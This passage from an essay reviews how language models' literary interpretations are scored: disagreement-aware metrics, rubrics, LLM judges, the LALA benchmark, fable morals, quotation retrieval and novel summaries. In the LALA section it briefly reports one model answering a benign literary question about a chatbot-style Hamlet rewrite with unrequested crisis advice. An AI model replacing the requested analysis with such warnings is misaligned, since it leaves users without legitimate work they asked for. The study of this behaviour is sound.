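The majority label is easy to produce and understand, and it suits questions where most disagreement is error. For a question about theme, though, it rewards a system for guessing the most popular reading. Using several reference answers is fairer to minority readings, but it may also let in answers from careless readers. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) suggests using several human-written answers as examples and judging any unexpected reading against the text and the task.

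*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which systems predicted how people's answers would be distributed. One score is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. A system that gives "hard work" a probability of 1 would be 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8 away from the ten readers' 60/30/10 split, while a system that predicts 50/40/10 would be only 0.2 away.

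The competition scored predictions of ratings on a scale with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. In one of its examples, four people rated how close the questions "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are in meaning, from −5 to 5. They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average is 1.25, which isn't close to any of their ratings. A prediction that everyone would answer 1 has a distance of 3.25, while a prediction that half would answer −2 and half 5 has a distance of only 0.75.

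Some scores that allow for disagreement still favour predictions near the middle of the scale. In SemEval-2026 Task 5, five readers rated how plausible one meaning of an ambiguous word was in a short story, and systems had to predict the rating. A prediction counted as accurate if it fell within one standard deviation of the readers' average (*SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, 2026). Suppose three readers answer 1 and two answer 5. The average is 2.6 and the standard deviation about 2, so a prediction of 3, which no reader gave, is accurate, but a prediction of 5 is not. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was accurate on 79.4% of the test items. This is a reasonable result for an older model, but it does not show that the model recognised which stories divided readers.

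Matching the distribution of readers' answers is also an odd test of comprehension, because it measures knowledge of readers as much as knowledge of the story. A person who understands the fable well can defend one moral without knowing what share of readers would choose it.

A rubric lists the points an expert thinks a good answer must contain. A grader can use it to credit reasoning and to recognise an answer in unfamiliar words. But the score depends heavily on what one person chose to include, as a pyramid score does when it is built from a single summary.

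LLM judges make it practical to score open answers, but they can reward the wrong qualities. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared human and language model ratings of interpretations of interview excerpts. Where the ratings differed most, the model rewarded following the format and staying close to the literal words, while people looked for deeper engagement with what the speaker meant.

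Comparisons with people can also make a model judge look better than it is. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, explain that researchers usually compare a judge with the median of several human ratings, but compare people with one another's individual ratings. The median smooths out personal quirks, so it is easier to match. A fair test compares each person with the median of the others. On three datasets about software, the best judges from the original studies scored below people overall on this test, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. On the most disputed summaries of code, one judge seemed to outperform people at rating content, but so did a held-out human when put in the judge's place. The advantage came from selecting items on which the other raters disagreed. These datasets are far from literature,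 but the same problem would arise with any ratings.

### An exam with experts' answers

Foster and colleagues' benchmark, LALA, published in October 2026, is a large recent attempt to score open answers about language and literature. Seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars wrote 236 questions, each with an ideal answer. Six of the people who wrote ideal answers graded the responses of seventeen models, giving each response 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it covered the ideal answer and whether it was accurate and relevant. A score of 50% therefore means an average of one point per question, often for partly correct answers.

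OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, marked a second set of answers, which the models had given to reworded versions of the questions. The table covers the 222 questions with usable rewordings.

| Model | Human assessors | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.1% | 41.6% |
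| DeepSeek R1 | 49.1% | 38.1% |
| Average of all 17 | 39.7% | 33.4% |

No people took the test, so there is no way to tell whether a good literature student would score above or below 72.3%. Two of the 17 models were base models, which can continue a text but have not been trained to answer questions. Both scored below 3%, which pulled the average down from what it would be for ordinary chatbots.

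On the 40 questions in literary analysis, the models averaged 35.1%. Leaving out the base models would raise this to 40% at most. Sol's separate marks suggest why the average was so low. On average, the answers earned 83.7% of the marks for relevance, but 36.9% for accuracy and 27.6% for coverage of the ideal answer. The largest problem was that they left out much of what the expert considered necessary, but errors were also common.

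The omissions are clearest where a question has two good answers. One question was what "Drop the lore man" implies. In DeepSeek R1's answer, the listener was impatient and did not want the backstory. In Gemini's, the listener was friendly and wanted to hear everything. Gemini's answer included the other meaning of "drop" only to rule it out. The ideal answer requires both readings. Some readers who know the slang might prefer Gemini's answer, in which case the difference would partly reflect background knowledge. But both answers also described the listener's feelings, which such a short exchange does not establish. Scoring against a majority label would have marked one of these answers correct despite the fault they share.

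Other LALA questions are open in form but have a definite answer. One quotes Othello calling Desdemona "Excellent wretch!" and asks how the speech shows his jealous suspicions. The speech shows none, because he isn't suspicious yet, and "wretch" was a term of tenderness. Another question rewrites Hamlet's soliloquy in the style of a chatbot, and a correct answer has to explain how the style changes the speech. All 17 models scored zero on this question. Sol treated the passage as a possible sign that the user was suicidal and offered crisis advice.

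The scores depend on the ideal answers. For about 50 questions, Foster and colleagues say that the ideal answer is only one example of a correct answer, and the assessors had to judge each response on its merits. Only one person scored each response, so nobody can calculate how well the assessors agreed. The assessors could also see which model had written each response.

Sol ranked the models almost exactly as the human assessors did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.988 (1 means an identical order). Scores on individual questions correlated at only 0.619, and 20.7% of them differed by at least a full point. Agreement on individual questions was lower partly because people and Sol marked different sets of answers. But individual errors also tend to cancel out over 222 questions, and these models differ so much that even a rough judge could put most of them in order. In a survey of research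 on stories, Liu and colleagues also found that LLM judges rank story-writing systems much as people do, but agree with people only weakly or moderately on single stories.

Qwen3 14B, a weaker judge, graded the same answers as Sol and agreed with its scores 66.5% of the time. In one question, Jane asks Rob where he got a gardener's number, and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. He is pretending that she means his bright blue shirt, since "number" can also mean an item of clothing. One model explained the joke with a vinyl record that isn't in the question. Qwen gave this full marks, and Sol gave it zero. Evidently, an answer that neatly explains a double meaning can satisfy a judge that has not understood the joke.

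### Closer to the average than any one reader

Wu and Piper compared the morals their readers drew with morals from models that answered as if they came from the same countries. Those from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more similar to the human morals than the human morals were to one another. In a separate survey, readers consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to other people's, so the models outperformed people by the usual standards.

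However, a measure like this favours typical answers, because an answer that combines the most common ideas tends to be closer to each person's answer than those answers are to one another. The models' answers also varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's morals in 12 of the 14 languages. For a Korean story, GPT-4o's morals included "Self-sacrifice can bring great love", while a German reader wrote "Fate takes strange paths."

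Wu and Piper also used GPT-4o to check the morals against ten widely shared values, such as security and benevolence. It found none of these values in 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the models' morals. When Gemini did the checking, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%, so the difference was in the same direction but its size is uncertain. The researchers had discarded about 12% of the human morals for resembling AI output, which could have exaggerated the contrast, but the main similarity results held when they restored them. Both models are now old, and the readers saw translated plot summaries, not novels.

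A system can match the average reader's ratings better than a typical reader does without reading the text, so closeness to an average can mean little. In *LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 81 adults read short literary excerpts in seven pieces and rated their feelings after each piece. On arousal, or how stirred up they felt, a typical reader's ratings had a correlation of 0.27 with the average of the other readers. A baseline that never saw the excerpt, and used only the usual rise and fall of ratings across the other excerpts, reached 0.47.

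The ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched human ratings of the same excerpt better than those of the 38 others, even after the researchers removed the usual pattern from the human ratings. When readers' feelings became clearly more or less pleasant than that pattern predicted, the models got the direction right 69–76% of the time. The models were responding to the particular text, but these results don't show that they could reproduce the range of responses among readers.

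People who want an interpretation rather than a consensus may find a typical answer disappointing. In *Story Ribbons* (2025), a study of a tool that uses a language model to chart novels, eight participants said the model missed deeper literary insights. For *Little Women*, the model repeatedly emphasized Amy's selfishness and Jo's kindness, though one reader thought both sisters were flawed and a bit selfish.

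### Finding the missing quotation

*Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* tests whether models and people can supply a quotation missing from a piece of literary criticism. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over people is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives a human score of 50%, but the tables give 55%, and that score comes from one person, one of the paper's two authors, who has a degree in English literature and attempted 40 of the 292 items. She found 22 of the 40 missing quotations and Gemini found 25, or 23 when it didn't have to explain its choice. A difference of one to three items could easily be chance. She had also helped select the items, which may have given her an advantage, and she spent about 12 minutes on each, compared with Gemini's 45 seconds.

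The individual answers are more informative than the totals. In one item, a critic describes Chillingworth, the villain of *The Scarlet Letter*, as a figure from melodrama at the moment he recognises Hester Prynne. The expert hesitated between two quotations, one describing his uneven shoulders and the other describing horror writhing across his face "like a snake". She correctly chose the snake because its exaggeration fitted the word "melodrama". Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 all chose the shoulders. That quotation describes the right man at the right moment, but it doesn't illustrate the melodrama, which is why the critic needed a quotation.

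In another item, about Justine's trial in *Frankenstein*, the expert and Gemini chose the same wrong passage, which describes the public's hostile reaction to Elizabeth's speech in Justine's defence. That passage fits the surrounding argument well, but the critic had quoted a sentence about Frankenstein's own gloomy thoughts. With a single reference answer, this sensible choice scores zero, as a random sentence would.

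The models also quoted too much. The expert's quotations averaged 2.1 times the length of the original, compared with 3.0 to 3.5 times for Gemini and 4.8 times for GPT-4.1. A longer quotation is more likely to include the right sentences, so some of the models' success may come from quoting more text.

### Which parts of a novel a summary covers

*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compares what people and models include when they summarise a novel, a task with no single correct answer. It uses Wikipedia plot summaries of 150 out-of-copyright novels and summaries of the same books by nine models. GPT-OSS 120B matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. Two people did the same for four of the novels and reached a kappa of 0.74, so they agreed well on which events a sentence referred to. The model's matches had an F1 score of 80 out of 100 against theirs.

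The table averages over each model's summaries from four versions of the instructions. Two versions included the full text, and two gave only the title and author. A position of 0 is the start of the book and 1 is the end.

| Summaries by | Chapters left out | Chapters per sentence | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 22% | 1.95 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 2.67 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 2.03 | 0.57 |
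| Qwen 3.5 27B | 38% | 2.02 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35% | 2.24 | 0.49 |

The best models covered about as many chapters as the editors, so neither left large gaps. But a sentence from GPT-5.4 typically spanned more of the book, which suggests broader statements with less detail. Most models also gave more space to the end of the novel, while the editors covered the whole novel fairly evenly. This imbalance was larger when models had the full text (an average position in the book of 0.56 to 0.57) than when they had only the title (0.53), so they were probably not copying the emphasis of memorised summaries. One possible cause is that models have read the end of the book most recently when they start to write.

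The differences in position are small, and Wikipedia editors are not typical readers. Several people work on each summary, often over years, under guidelines about what a plot summary should contain. Giving the models those guidelines did not remove the difference. It is also not clear that a summary is better for covering the story evenly. The hotel story makes sense only once the car has stopped at the old man's house, so a good summary might well dwell on the last few lines. Counting chapters cannot show whether a summary emphasises the ending because it explains everything before it or only because it came last.
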